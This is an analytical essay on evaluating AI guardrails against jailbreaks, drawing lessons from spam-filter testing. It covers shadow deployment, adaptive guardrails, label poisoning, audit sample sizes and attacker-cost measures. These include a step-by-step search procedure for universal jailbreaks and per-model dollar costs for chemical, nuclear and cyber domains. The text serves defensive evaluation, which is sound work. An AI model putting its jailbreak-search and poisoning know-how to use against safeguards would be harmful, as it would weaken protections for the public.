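Live tests use mail as it arrives. Virus Bulletin's *MIT Spam Conference 2007* (2007) describes a plan for filters to compete on live mail for 24 hours at that year's Conference on Email and Anti-Spam (CEAS). The filters would get full delivery information, so they could use almost any technique, including the reputation checks that TREC had excluded. The organisers also planned to simulate user feedback. For 2008, CEAS offered both a live stream and private collections run with TREC's software, which shared some data. Entering the same filter in both could show how much it relied on live information about senders. However, a day gives senders very little time to adapt.

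Virus Bulletin, which tests and certifies security products, has run live comparisons for much longer. Grooten (2009), in *Anti-spam comparative review May 2009*, presented the first. By 2015, according to Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam comparative review September 2015* (2015), the score was:

final score = spam catch rate − 5 × weighted false alarm rate

The basic award required at least 98 points and fast enough delivery. A product that caught 99.8% of spam with a weighted false alarm rate of 0.4% would have scored 97.8 and failed.

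*VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) describes the test from the second quarter of 2026, whose public part covered ten full products and one open-source filter. One product, Bitdefender GravityZone Premium, caught 99.982% of spam and 99.940% of phishing with no false alarms, according to Virus Bulletin (2026). In March it had caught 99.979% of spam, so its misses fell from 21 to 18 per 100,000 spam messages.

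Such small differences can easily come from the choice of test mail. In the June results, the same product missed about 9 in 100,000 spam messages supplied by Project Honey Pot and 80 in 100,000 supplied by Abusix. If the next test took more of its spam from Abusix, the product would appear to have got worse.

The public results may also make the products as a group look better than they are, because half of the products in the 2026 test took part privately and their results remain unpublished. A vendor that expects a poor result has an obvious reason to take part privately. However, the testers can't quietly change the plan to suit a product. AMTSO's *Virus Bulletin VBSpam Q2 2026* (2026), a record kept by a standards body for security testing, shows that they announced the test on April 1, a month before it began.

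Repeated live tests can detect sudden changes. Virus Bulletin (2012) reported in November 2012 that many catch rates had improved after falling earlier in the year. Virus Bulletin (2013) reported that by the following March, nine of 19 full products missed at least twice the share of spam they had missed in the previous test, and only three had improved. When so many products get worse at once, the most likely cause is a change in the mail. Someone who tested only one product could not have ruled out a fault in that product, and an AI company that tests only its own guardrail has the same problem.

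Even in a live test, spammers can react only indirectly. They don't find out which products in the test caught their messages, but the same products protect paying customers, and spammers can notice when mail to those customers stops getting through. The test mail may therefore contain reactions to popular products, but it contains none to a product that has just come out, so a new product might look better in its first test than after a year on the market.

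### Testing guardrails on real traffic

The closest equivalent for guardrails is shadow deployment, in which the new guardrail scores real traffic but only the old one decides what to block. This gives the operator a good estimate of the new guardrail's false alarm rate and running cost before it affects any user. In a month-long trial, for example, Cunningham and colleagues measured how much traffic their probe sent on for a closer check.

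Developers can also use shadow deployment to compare two guardrails without reviewing every flag. Suppose that out of 10 million exchanges, the old guardrail flags 5,000 and the new one flags 4,000, with 3,000 flagged by both. Reviewers can skip those 3,000 and read the 2,000 that only the old one flagged and the 1,000 that only the new one flagged. If they find one harmful exchange in the first group and four in the second, the new guardrail caught three more harmful exchanges with 1,000 fewer flags. They still don't know how many harmful exchanges both guardrails missed.

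Shadow deployment is no better than a replay for measuring how attackers adapt, because they can't react to a guardrail that never blocks anything. The new guardrail also can't score the rest of an answer that the old one cut off, because that text doesn't exist.

A public contest has the opposite strength. In Anthropic's contest of February 2025, attackers had a week to react to the guardrail, while the company left the guardrail unchanged. To find out what happens when both sides can adapt, a company could hold a contest every few months and patch the guardrail between rounds:

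| Test | Can the filter adapt? | Can attackers react to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Yes | No |
| Virus Bulletin's live tests | Yes | Only through the product's real customers |
| Shadow deployment | Yes | No |
| Single contest with no patches | No | Yes |
| Repeated contests with patches | Between rounds | Yes |

If a contest is repeated and participants take 40 hours to find a universal jailbreak in the first round but 20 hours in the second, the guardrail may have become weaker or the participants may have become more skilled. Keeping the first round's guardrail as an extra target in the second would help distinguish these explanations. If new participants of similar experience now break the old guardrail in 10 hours, attackers have improved a lot and the patches have probably helped. The prizes and rules would also have to stay the same between rounds.

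### Guardrails that keep learning

Some researchers have built guardrails that continue to learn after release, as spam filters do. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, developed one with Transurban, a toll road company that uses an AI model for customer service. The guardrail measures how far each prompt is from its training examples. An unusual prompt triggers a small update that teaches the guardrail to block similar prompts.

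The researchers tested it on ten known types of jailbreak, one type at a time. As in the TREC protocol, the guardrail first classified each prompt and then learned from it. After each update, they measured how many of 50 other jailbreaks of the same type it blocked. It reached its best result after a median of two updates, compared with four for LlamaGuard, a widely used guardrail that they updated in the same way. On ordinary prompts, its median F1 score was 85%, against 80% for the best version of LlamaGuard. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of harmful items caught:

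F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

These results are probably too favourable. The researchers began with 1,050 jailbreaks but used only the 992 that the guardrail had correctly recognised as unusual. In real use, the guardrail would learn nothing from the other 58. The test for false alarms used ordinary prompts and no harmless ones written in the same unusual styles as the jailbreaks, so a guardrail that learned to block everything in those styles would have done very well. The jailbreaks also came from a fixed collection, so no attacker responded to the guardrail's updates.

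*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in commercial use at Sangfor, a Chinese security company. Staff collect new kinds of attack from customers, their own red-teaming and published research. Software also searches live traffic for groups of at least 30 conversations that differ from the training data. Once a person has confirmed a threat, AI models write about 4,000 harmful and harmless examples, check them, and keep those most useful for correcting the current guardrail's mistakes. The system then trains a new version of the guardrail on these examples and those kept from earlier rounds.

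A new version goes into service only if its F1 score is at least 95% on the new threat and has fallen by no more than five points on any earlier threat. Between April and June 2026, the system met this standard for 14 of 15 new threats, typically within a day. The other threat, an attack in a language with little training data, went to human staff after two failed attempts.

Ming and colleagues give detailed results for six of the threats, in the order in which they dealt with them. These are F1 scores, as percentages:

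| New threat | Version before the update | Version after the update | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| First jailbreak technique | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| False claims about territory | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| False claims about physical safety | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Second jailbreak technique | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Third jailbreak technique | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

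The final version of the guardrail still did well on the earliest threats. The updates helped much less with threats it had not yet learned. On the third jailbreak technique, the first five updates together raised its score from 58.0% to 68.7%, and the sixth, which targeted that technique, raised it to 97.0%.

TREC scored a filter before giving it the label. By that standard, the relevant figure is the 64% average before each update, not the 98% average after it. But the researchers studied these threats because they had been getting through, so the 64% is not a fair measure of the guardrail's overall performance either.

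The results also can't show how attackers responded. Ming and colleagues drew most of their test items from real traffic but kept them fixed while the guardrail changed. A threat counts as closed when the guardrail passes the company's test, even if attackers have already found a variation that works. Sangfor could check for this by counting how many new variations of the same threat got through each week after an update.

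### Why nobody reports a missed jailbreak

A filter can learn from its mistakes only if somebody notices them, and even with spam, users notice surprisingly few. The man in Cormack and Lynam's study regularly checked his inbox and spam folder and reported the errors he found. Yet Cormack and Lynam's *TREC 2005 Spam Track Overview* found that his reports left 421 spam messages labelled as legitimate. That is a lot compared with the 605 SpamAssassin missed in the replay with true labels.

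Left uncorrected, those 421 labeling errors would have ruined the test. It would have counted 421 false alarms against a filter that correctly blocked every mislabeled message, when the best version of SpamAssassin actually had six. The researchers found the errors by checking the messages on which filters disagreed with the labels, much as they did for the public TREC collection.

Spam recipients want the spam to stop, so they have a reason to report messages the filter missed. A user who gets past a guardrail got what they wanted and has no reason to tell the company unless it pays for reports. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim but may never find out that anything went wrong.

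Users complain when a guardrail blocks a harmless request, but they rarely report the harmful requests it misses. If a company retrains the guardrail on these reports, the guardrail will tend to become more permissive, yet it will appear to be improving if the company relies on the same reports to evaluate it.

### How many exchanges to audit

Operators can find unreported misses by auditing a random sample of the traffic that the filter let through. Suppose a spam filter passes 10,000 messages and correctly blocks 7,800 spam messages. Reviewers read 500 of the passed messages and find that 10 of them, or 2%, are spam. That suggests the filter missed about 200 spam messages among the 10,000, so its estimated miss rate is 200 out of 8,000 spam messages, or 2.5%.

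The precision of the estimate depends mainly on how many harmful items the reviewers find. With x of them, the 95% margin of error is roughly 2/√x of the estimate. Ten give a margin of more than 60%, and it takes about 100 to bring it down to 20%. If a share q of the passed traffic is harmful, reviewers need to read about 3/q items for a 95% chance of finding even one, and about 100/q for a margin of 20%:

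| Harmful share of passed traffic | Sample to find at least one | Sample for a 20% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 150 | 5,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 100 million |

An audit works well for spam but badly for rare, serious misuse. If the guardrail misses nine of the ten harmful exchanges in the earlier example of 10 million, a random sample of n exchanges will include none of those nine with a probability of about (1 − n/10,000,000)⁹. To get this down to 5%, reviewers would have to read about 2.8 million exchanges. An AI judge could read that many, but if it wrongly flagged one harmless exchange in a thousand, people would still have to check about 2,800 false alarms.

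Reviewers can save work by concentrating on suspicious exchanges, such as those that scored just below the threshold. Suppose 10 million exchanges passed the filter, nine of them harmful, and eight of those nine are among the 100,000 with the highest scores. Reviewers would then find eight of the nine by reading 1% of the exchanges. But the best jailbreaks may get low scores, so reviewers also need to read a random sample of the rest. If they read 100,000 of the remaining 9.9 million and find nothing harmful, they can be 95% confident only that those 9.9 million contain no more than about 300 harmful exchanges.

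A company can measure its guardrail's miss rate more precisely by having its own red-teamers send attacks through ordinary accounts and counting how many the guardrail stops, because it then knows exactly how many attacks there were. That rate applies only to the kinds of attack the red-teamers thought of, whereas a random audit can turn up a kind that nobody expected.

### Poisoned feedback

A filter that learns from feedback gives attackers another way to influence it. They may be able to get harmful items labelled as harmless, which teaches the filter to let similar items through. They may also get harmless items labelled as harmful, which increases false alarms until the operator loosens the filter. A filter that learns from its own classifications is vulnerable even if it accepts no user reports, because each harmful item it passes becomes a training example labelled as harmless.

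Sangfor's system requires a person to confirm each new threat before retraining begins. Ming and colleagues say they keep this step deliberately, partly because it makes the system hard to poison. The system also trains each version from the same base model, so staff can discard a bad update without carrying any of it into the next version. Neither precaution guarantees that anyone will notice a bad update.

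Testers could measure a filter's sensitivity to poisoning by replaying the same traffic twice, once with correct labels and once with some deliberately wrong ones. Sculley and Wachman named malicious labels as a subject for further work in 2007. Random errors would be too mild a test, since an attacker would concentrate the wrong labels where they help most. Suppose a filter misses 2% of spam when all the labels are correct, and wrong labels aimed at a single campaign, 1% of the spam, raise the miss rate for that campaign to 60%. The overall miss rate rises only to about 2.6%, which an operator could easily mistake for ordinary drift. If the operator also uses the poisoned labels to score the filter, even that rise may not appear, because the filter and the labels are wrong about the same messages. The operator therefore needs to score the filter against separate labels from trusted reviewers,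 keep those labels out of its training, and break down the results by type of attack.

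## Attacker cost

Two filters with the same miss rate can give very different protection if one takes an afternoon to get past and the other takes months. Attacker cost is the time, queries, computation or money that an attacker must spend to get through. Classical computer security has a similar measure called the work factor, the computational effort needed to break a system. Enough computing power could in principle break most ciphers, so their designers ask whether any realistic opponent would have that much.

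Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, point out that tests of AI models seldom report anything comparable. In their example, two models receive a request for a defamatory article about a public figure. One complies immediately and the other on the tenth attempt. A test that allows ten attempts gives both models an attack success rate of 100%, although the second took ten times as much effort to break.

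Lowd and Meek asked a similar question about spam filters in 2005. They wanted to know how many test messages, or queries, a spammer needs to send to find one that gets past the filter and stays close to the original advertisement.

Suppose a spammer finds a version of a message that passes the filter after 20 tests, but it is so vague that it attracts only half as many customers as the original. After 500 tests, the spammer finds another version that loses only a tenth of the customers. The spammer runs the tests once but loses customers with every copy sent, so the longer search is probably worth it for a million copies.

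### Units of cost

Researchers measure attacker cost in four main units, and each leaves something out:

| Unit | What it measures well | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | How often the attacker has to contact the target | Work done elsewhere, and differences in effort between queries |
| Expert hours | Skilled human work | Differences between experts, and work done by software |
| Computation | Automated search | Human work |
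| Money | Several kinds of cost at once | Anything without a known price |

Attacks with the same query count can require very different amounts of effort. One attack that Ehghaghi and colleagues tested runs the target model more than a hundred times to prepare each attempt, while another picks a ready-made template, yet both count as one query per attempt.

An attacker can also develop an attack mostly on a model that anyone can download and then try it on the real target, so the target's operator sees only the last few queries. When Ehghaghi and colleagues tested this, attacks prepared on one model worked on 15% of requests to another.

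The cost of an attack in money depends partly on the price of the model. If a company halves the price of its model, an automated attack on that model costs about half as much, even though the filter is just as strong. If a test also reports the number of queries and the amount of text processed, later readers can recalculate the cost at new prices.

### Cost per success

The simplest formula divides what the attacker spends by how often the attack works:

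cost per success = average spend per request / attack success rate

In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) use the formula to assess a defence that trains a model to look for signs of manipulation in a conversation before answering. This defence is a form of refusal training, but the formula also works for guardrails.

In one test, an attack program made up to ten attempts at each request. Against an unprotected model, it averaged 3.4 attempts per request and succeeded on 95.8% of requests, or about 3.5 attempts per success. Against the same model with the defence, it averaged 9.2 attempts per request and succeeded on 16.7%, or about 55 attempts per success. Attempts per success rose about 16-fold, while average attempts per request rose less than threefold because the program stopped after ten.

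Miah and colleagues report this ratio for seven other attacks, which they call the Defense Robustness Index:

index = cost per success with the defence / cost per success without it

For their defence, the index ranges from 3.1 to 121.9, depending on the attack. The highest value is very uncertain because that attack succeeded on only 2 of 120 requests (1.7%). The 95% interval for the underlying success rate is about 0.2% to 5.9%, so if nothing else changed, the index could be anywhere from about 35 to 1,000.

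Attackers can switch to another attack, so a high index for one attack can overstate how much a defence raises their costs. Suppose that without a defence, attack A costs $10 per success and attack B costs $100. A defence with an index of 12 for A and 3 for B raises the costs to $120 and $300. A sensible attacker keeps using A and pays 12 times as much. If the index for A were 100, A would cost $1,000, and the attacker would switch to B and pay $300. An evaluation should therefore report the cost of the cheapest attack as well as the index for each one. Miah and colleagues count conversation turns for some attacks and whole attempts or rounds of search for others, so their results don't show which attack is cheapest.

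The attackers in Miah and colleagues' study knew nothing about the defence. Miah and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew which signs of manipulation the model checks for might write prompts that avoid them. Such an attacker would probably have a lower cost per success.

Cost per success counts every success as equally useful, which is reasonable for a spammer. For an attacker who needs one particular answer, the average underestimates the cost if that answer is harder to get than most.

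### Computation needed for a 50% success rate

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure cost in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. For a language model, they estimate:

operations ≈ 2 × number of parameters × number of tokens

The researchers let each attack make up to ten attempts at every request, then found the smallest average computation at which it succeeded on at least half of the requests. If an attack never reached half, they recorded the required computation as infinite.

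These are their results for three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, with costs in trillions of operations. The template attack is the cheap one, and the gradient attack is the one that runs the model many times per attempt:

| Model size (parameters) | Template attack: success rate | Template attack: cost | Gradient attack: success rate | Gradient attack: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 99% | 8.2 | 99% | 20.0 |
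| 3 billion | 98% | 13.4 | 81% | 173.7 |
| 7 billion | 94% | 22.8 | 73% | 399.7 |

With the template attack, the success rates were nearly the same, but the largest model took 2.8 times as much computation to break as the smallest. With the gradient attack, it took 20 times as much.

Much of that increase may reflect model size rather than resistance to attack. Under the formula, a model with 14 times as many parameters uses 14 times as much computation to process the same text. A company could therefore raise this measure of attacker cost just by making its model larger. Someone attacking a model over the internet pays the company's price per query, not directly for the computation.

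The totals are also hard to reconcile with the study's description, in which a judge with 8 billion parameters reads at least 1,800 tokens, on average, after each attempt. By the study's formula, one such reading takes about 29 trillion operations, more than the total for the template attack on any of these models. Comparisons between attacks and models are probably more reliable than the absolute figures.

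Ehghaghi and colleagues found that extra safety training made the small model Qwen3-4B harder to attack by two methods but easier by a third. The template attack needed 24.5 trillion operations after the training, up from 21.2 trillion, and an attack in which another model rewrites the prompt needed 44.8 trillion, up from 31.3 trillion. The gradient attack, which had never reached a 50% success rate before the training, reached it at 189 trillion. Templates needed the least computation in both cases, so an attacker trying to save computation would have needed only about 16% more after the training.

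### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI's leaderboard measures cost in dollars. Timm and colleagues imagine an attacker who has a large pool of candidate jailbreaks and wants one that works on at least 75% of harmful requests in a domain. The attacker goes through the candidates in random order:

1. Try the candidate on eight requests.
2. Discard it if it works on fewer than four.
3. Otherwise, test it on more requests, up to 103 in total.
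4. Stop if it passes this longer test, and go on to the next candidate if it fails.

The researchers chose 103 requests because that is enough to distinguish, fairly reliably, a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. The estimated cost is:

cost = price per attempt × (8 + 95s) × (candidates / expected successes) × overlap correction

Here, s is the average chance that a candidate survives the first eight requests. The expected successes are the number of candidates in the pool expected to pass both tests. The overlap correction discounts successful candidates that share techniques, which raises the cost.

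Suppose each attempt costs 2 cents, 5% of candidates survive the first test, and 20 out of 1,000 are expected to pass both. On average, the attacker makes 12.75 attempts per candidate and tries 50 candidates per success. With an overlap correction of 1.6, each success costs 0.02 × 12.75 × 50 × 1.6, or about $20. An attacker who skipped the first test and tried every candidate on 103 requests would pay about $165.

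Using 1,000 randomly assembled candidates, Timm and colleagues estimated the cost of a universal jailbreak in any of their five domains at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The costs for individual domains were:

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | Over $14,200 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
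| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | Over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | Over $14,200 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | Over $14,200 |

The ranking of the models is more reliable than the dollar amounts. For Grok 4.5, the median cost across domains is $164 with the standard first test and $925 without it. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it rises from $393 to about $3,300 without the test. Timm and colleagues also varied several other assumptions, and the order of the models never changed.

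The estimates also exclude the cost of obtaining FAR.AI's tools and the risk that the company notices the attempts and closes the account. But FAR.AI's judge misses almost a quarter of successful answers, which probably makes jailbreaks look rarer and more expensive than they are.

### What "over $14,200" means

The $14,200 figure applies wherever the random search found no universal jailbreak. In those cases the formula would divide by zero, so Timm and colleagues replace the expected number of successes with 3, using the same reasoning that puts an upper bound of 3/n on the success rate after n failures.

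A bound of this kind depends on how much testing the researchers did. If they had tried twice as many candidates and still found nothing, the bound for the same model would have doubled. Researchers also can't use the bound to rank models that reach it. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which it describes as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol". If FAR.AI had tested both in July and found no jailbreaks, both models would have had the same result.

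The exact amount is doubtful too, because the bound is the same for four models from four companies. It is also the same for an attacker who skips the first test, although under the formula that attacker's search would be up to 13 times as expensive.

The formula estimates an attacker's average cost, although Timm and colleagues interpret the bound as the least an attacker would have to spend. Some attackers will be lucky and spend less. If each candidate has the same small chance of success and the average cost is exactly $14,200, about half of attackers would succeed for less than $10,000 and one in ten for less than $1,500.

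The bound also covers only random combinations of known techniques. It excludes attacks that search against the live target, because running them on every request would have cost too much. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests AI models, announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. The leaderboard doesn't show whether an attacker with a technique like that would pay more or less than $14,200.

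### What an expert adds

An experienced red-teamer also assembled 500 candidates from the same techniques. Of these, 385 (77%) were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 231 (46%) for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 63 (6.3%) and 18 (1.8%) of the 1,000 random candidates.

The expert mostly made better use of weaknesses that the random search had also found. Across these two models and the five domains, random and expert candidates had their highest success rates in much the same places.

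The published costs cover only random search. An expert would try far fewer candidates and spend less on queries, but their time also costs money. At $100 an hour, one hour would cost more than the entire random search against Grok 4.5. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, an expert would save money only if they finished in under about three hours. No one has estimated the cost of the years of experience that made up most of the expert's contribution.

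A single figure per model can also hide changes in opposite directions. Grok 4.5 was better protected against biological misuse than Grok 4.3, the previous version, but easier to jailbreak overall. Ten of the expert's candidates were universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3, and none were for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 or more, and random search found more in total for Grok 4.5.

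### Serious failures per thousand queries

Anthropic has used paid red-teamers to measure how many queries it takes to break successive versions of its classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues counted a serious vulnerability whenever one attack got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. An answer was detailed enough if it scored at least half as high as one from a model without safeguards. The intervals below are 95% intervals calculated from their counts:

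| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 (0.010–0.032) | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 (0.001–0.032) | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system without a probe | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 (0.003–0.021) | 0.036% |
| Final system with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 (0.0001–0.028) | 0.050% |

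Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the exchange classifier was substantially more robust than the older pair of classifiers, with less than half the rate of serious vulnerabilities, but chance could reasonably explain the difference. The two intervals overlap almost completely. Overlap doesn't rule out a real difference, so a direct comparison is fairer. If the two systems were equally easy to break, we would expect the 15 vulnerabilities to be split in proportion to the queries each system received, and the exchange classifier would have two or fewer about 25% of the time.

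The evidence is better for the three newer systems together, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were as easy to break as the older one, they would have so few vulnerabilities only about 4% or 5% of the time. They also refused less real traffic, so they didn't achieve this by being stricter.

Even that calculation wrongly treats the queries as independent attempts. The older classifiers and the exchange classifier also protected different Claude models, and the researchers changed the questions and the bounties before testing the two-stage system.

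The time it took to find vulnerabilities is also hard to interpret. For the older classifiers, people reported spending an average of 27 hours on each of the four attacks that answered all eight questions. The only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Serious vulnerabilities in the two-stage system took 33 hours on average, and the only one in the final system took 30 hours. Cunningham and colleagues note that 30 hours was the longest time to a first vulnerability for any of the systems, so someone must have found the exchange classifier's other vulnerability in less than 100 hours. The later systems would look much weaker by comparison if 100 hours were typical for the exchange classifier.

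These times also leave out the hours spent by red-teamers who failed. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious vulnerability. The person who found it needed 30 hours, but an employer who didn't know in advance who would succeed would have paid for all 1,736. A report should therefore give the total hours as well as the hours spent by successful red-teamers.

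Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and considerable effort. So the bounty hunters' results don't show what better-equipped attackers would need.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) contains the best-known measurement of attacker effort in hours. The Institute's experts looked for universal jailbreaks for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. They needed 10 minutes for the earlier system and more than seven hours for the later one, about 40 times as long. The jailbreaks worked on 98% of requests to the earlier system and 89% to the later one.

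The Institute also found large differences between systems and kinds of request:

| Comparison | Less protected | Better protected |
|---|---|---|
| Two companies' models, biological requests | 30 minutes | Over 5 hours |
| One model, other requests and biological requests | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| Open-weight and closed models | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

The 40-fold increase therefore applies only to one heavily defended domain in two systems. Someone who wanted help with a different kind of harm, or who used a different model, might have noticed no change.

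Each of these times comes from a single successful effort by a small group, so luck may have played a large part. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who leads the Institute's red team, calls the time needed for an attack "a pretty rough metric" and says the Institute is working on better ones. The Institute expects that a novice would take far longer to develop an attack like the one on the later system.

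An equally skilled outsider might also need more time, because companies sometimes give the Institute special access. For tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI supplied prototypes and versions of its models without some of the guardrails. It also let the testers read its monitoring models' reasoning and switched off some protections so that they could attack the parts separately. Such access helps testers find weaknesses before criminals do, but it makes the hours they spend a poor estimate of the time a criminal would need.

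The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports on a more recent test, in which the Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI provided for the test, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the Institute could not verify the final version.

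Cyber requests had been much easier to get answered than biological ones, so the six hours they took in 2026 may be a big improvement for that domain, even though biological requests had already taken seven hours in 2025. To show whether safeguards are still improving, the Institute would have to publish times for the same kind of request on successive models.

### Finding a jailbreak and reusing it

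In the Institute's comparison, the 10 minutes covered finding and applying an attack that was already public, while the seven hours included developing a new one. The 40-fold increase therefore partly reflects the extra time it takes to discover a jailbreak rather than reuse one.

The increase still reflects progress, since the experts would presumably have used a public attack on the later system if a good one had existed. But nobody knows how long it took to invent the public attack used on the earlier system. If it took five hours, the time needed to discover an attack rose from about five hours to seven. Once the new attack exists, applying it again might take 10 minutes.

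The difference is easy to express in a formula. If discovery costs D, each use costs R, and attackers use the jailbreak n times in total before it stops working, then:

average cost per use = D / n + R

Suppose a jailbreak takes 7 hours to discover and 10 minutes to use. Someone who discovers it and uses it once spends 7 hours and 10 minutes. If the discoverer shares it and people use it 100 times in total, the average falls to about 14 minutes per use. People who copy it spend only 10 minutes per use.

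A spammer may use the same jailbreak millions of times, so the cost of discovering it hardly matters unless the filter changes very quickly. Someone seeking a weapon might use it only for the few dozen questions needed for one project. The operator can raise the attacker's average cost per use by making jailbreaks harder to discover, making each use more expensive, or patching a jailbreak before it has been used many times.

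Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public jailbreak prompts to work less well because companies patch the ones that circulate widely, so they rebuilt the underlying techniques in new forms. Their figures of $58 and $278 are therefore mostly the cost of recombining known ideas, which lies somewhere between the cost of copying a prompt and the cost of inventing a new technique. Testers could measure all three costs by trying public prompts unchanged, then timing an expert who is allowed to adapt known techniques, and finally timing one who has to find something new.

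Some jailbreaks also make the model's answers worse each time someone uses them. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on a set of difficult science questions, which it normally answered with 74.2% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 49% and 32.3% under two attacks that had got past the older classifiers. An attacker who gets past the filter this way receives worse advice and may not be able to tell which parts are wrong.

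This protection may not last. Timm and colleagues cite research from 2026 suggesting that the loss of quality disappears as models become more capable. A jailbreak could then become more useful even if it took just as long to find.

### When software does the searching

Hours of expert work are a less useful measure when software does much of the work. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how a model refused a dangerous request but eventually complied after the Institute's testers used their own program to send it thousands of questions.

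A reported time of six hours could mean that one person worked for all six hours, or that they worked for half an hour and a program ran for the rest. With enough computers, a search that takes 1,000 hours on one machine can finish in an afternoon. Testers should therefore report human working time, elapsed time and computation separately.

Suppose an expert needs seven hours to find a jailbreak by hand. A year later, an AI attacker does most of the work against exactly the same filter:

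| | Expert alone | Expert with AI attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's time | 7 hours | 30 minutes |
| Expert's pay, at $100 an hour | $700 | $50 |
| Computation and model fees | $50 | $200 |
| Total | $750 | $250 |

In this invented example, the expert's hours fall by a factor of 14 and the total cost by a factor of three, while spending on computation quadruples. An operator who tracked only computation would think the filter had become harder to break. Total cost is the best guide to what an attacker would have to pay, but an operator can't tell from it that the filter stayed the same.

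Defenders can automate the search too. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip, to look for universal jailbreaks. At an assumed price of $1.50 an hour, that would cost about $1 million. This is not an estimate of an attacker's cost, because OpenAI was looking for many jailbreaks to fix and an attacker needs only one.

Automated attackers have one great advantage for measurement: unlike people, they don't gain experience between tests. Testers can store an attack program and run it again months later. In another invented example, testers run two versions of an attack program against two versions of a filter and record the cost of finding a jailbreak:

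| | January filter | July filter |
|---|---|---|
| January attacker | $400 | $900 |
| July attacker | $150 | $350 |

The July filter is more than twice as expensive to break as the January filter for either attacker, but attackers have become cheaper even faster, so the cost fell from $400 for the January pair to $350 for the July pair. An operator who compared only those two figures might wrongly conclude that the filter had become slightly worse.

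This comparison only works if the testers can run the old attack program unchanged. If the program depends on a commercial model that its provider later withdraws, they can't repeat the test, so it's better to build it on a model they can download and keep. They also need to keep developing new attack programs, in case the filter's developers train the filter on the old program's attacks.

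## When a higher cost stops an attacker

FAR.AI's estimates of the cost of a universal jailbreak range from $58 to more than $14,200. Whether such a cost deters anyone depends on what the attacker stands to gain. A filter deters an attacker when the expected cost of getting through exceeds the expected gain:

C > p × V

Here C is what the attacker expects to spend, p is the chance that spending it gets them through the filter, and V is what getting through is worth to them. A filter can raise C or lower p. V depends on what the attacker wants and what else they could do instead, so evaluators can't learn it from a filter's test results.

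### A spammer's profit

Spammers can make this calculation for each message. Sending it pays if:

d × b × m > c

Here d is the share of messages that reach an inbox, b is the share of recipients who then buy something, m is the profit per sale, and c is the price of sending one message.

In an invented example, a spammer pays $20 to send a million messages, and filters let 2% of them through. One in 50,000 people who receive a message buys something, which earns the spammer $60 before the cost of sending. Each million messages therefore brings in an average of $24 from 0.4 sales, leaving a profit of $4. If the filters block 99% of the spam instead of 98%, half as many messages get through, the $24 falls to $12, and the spammer loses $8 per million messages and ends the campaign.

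If sending a million messages costs only $5, the same improvement cuts the spammer's profit from $19 to $7. The spammer now has to send about 2.7 million messages to make the $19 that one million used to earn. A better filter can therefore lead to more spam if spamming stays profitable.

### What the Storm botnet earned

The share of recipients who buy is the hardest of these quantities to measure. For *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) infiltrated Storm, a large botnet, to measure how often spam led to sales. They ran eight of the machines that relayed orders from Storm's owners to the infected computers that sent the spam. They changed the links in the spam that these orders produced to lead to a harmless copy of the advertised website. On the copy of Storm's pharmacy site, they counted a sale when a visitor tried to check out, and showed an error message instead of taking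 payment.

These are their results for 26 days of pharmacy spam in March and April 2008:

| Stage | Number | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Messages addressed | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the pharmacy site | 10,522 | 0.00303% |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.0000081% |

The spam produced one purchase for every 12.4 million messages. The orders would have totaled $2,731.88, and pharmacies typically paid spammers a commission of 40–50%. At 50%, the sender would have earned about $3.93 per million messages. Hiring someone to send the spam cost just under $80 per million, about 20 times as much.

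The Storm botnet kept sending pharmacy spam anyway. Kanich and colleagues suggest that its owners ran the campaign themselves, so they didn't pay the market price for sending. Their main expense would then have been developing and maintaining the botnet, which the researchers guess took the equivalent of two or three good programmers.

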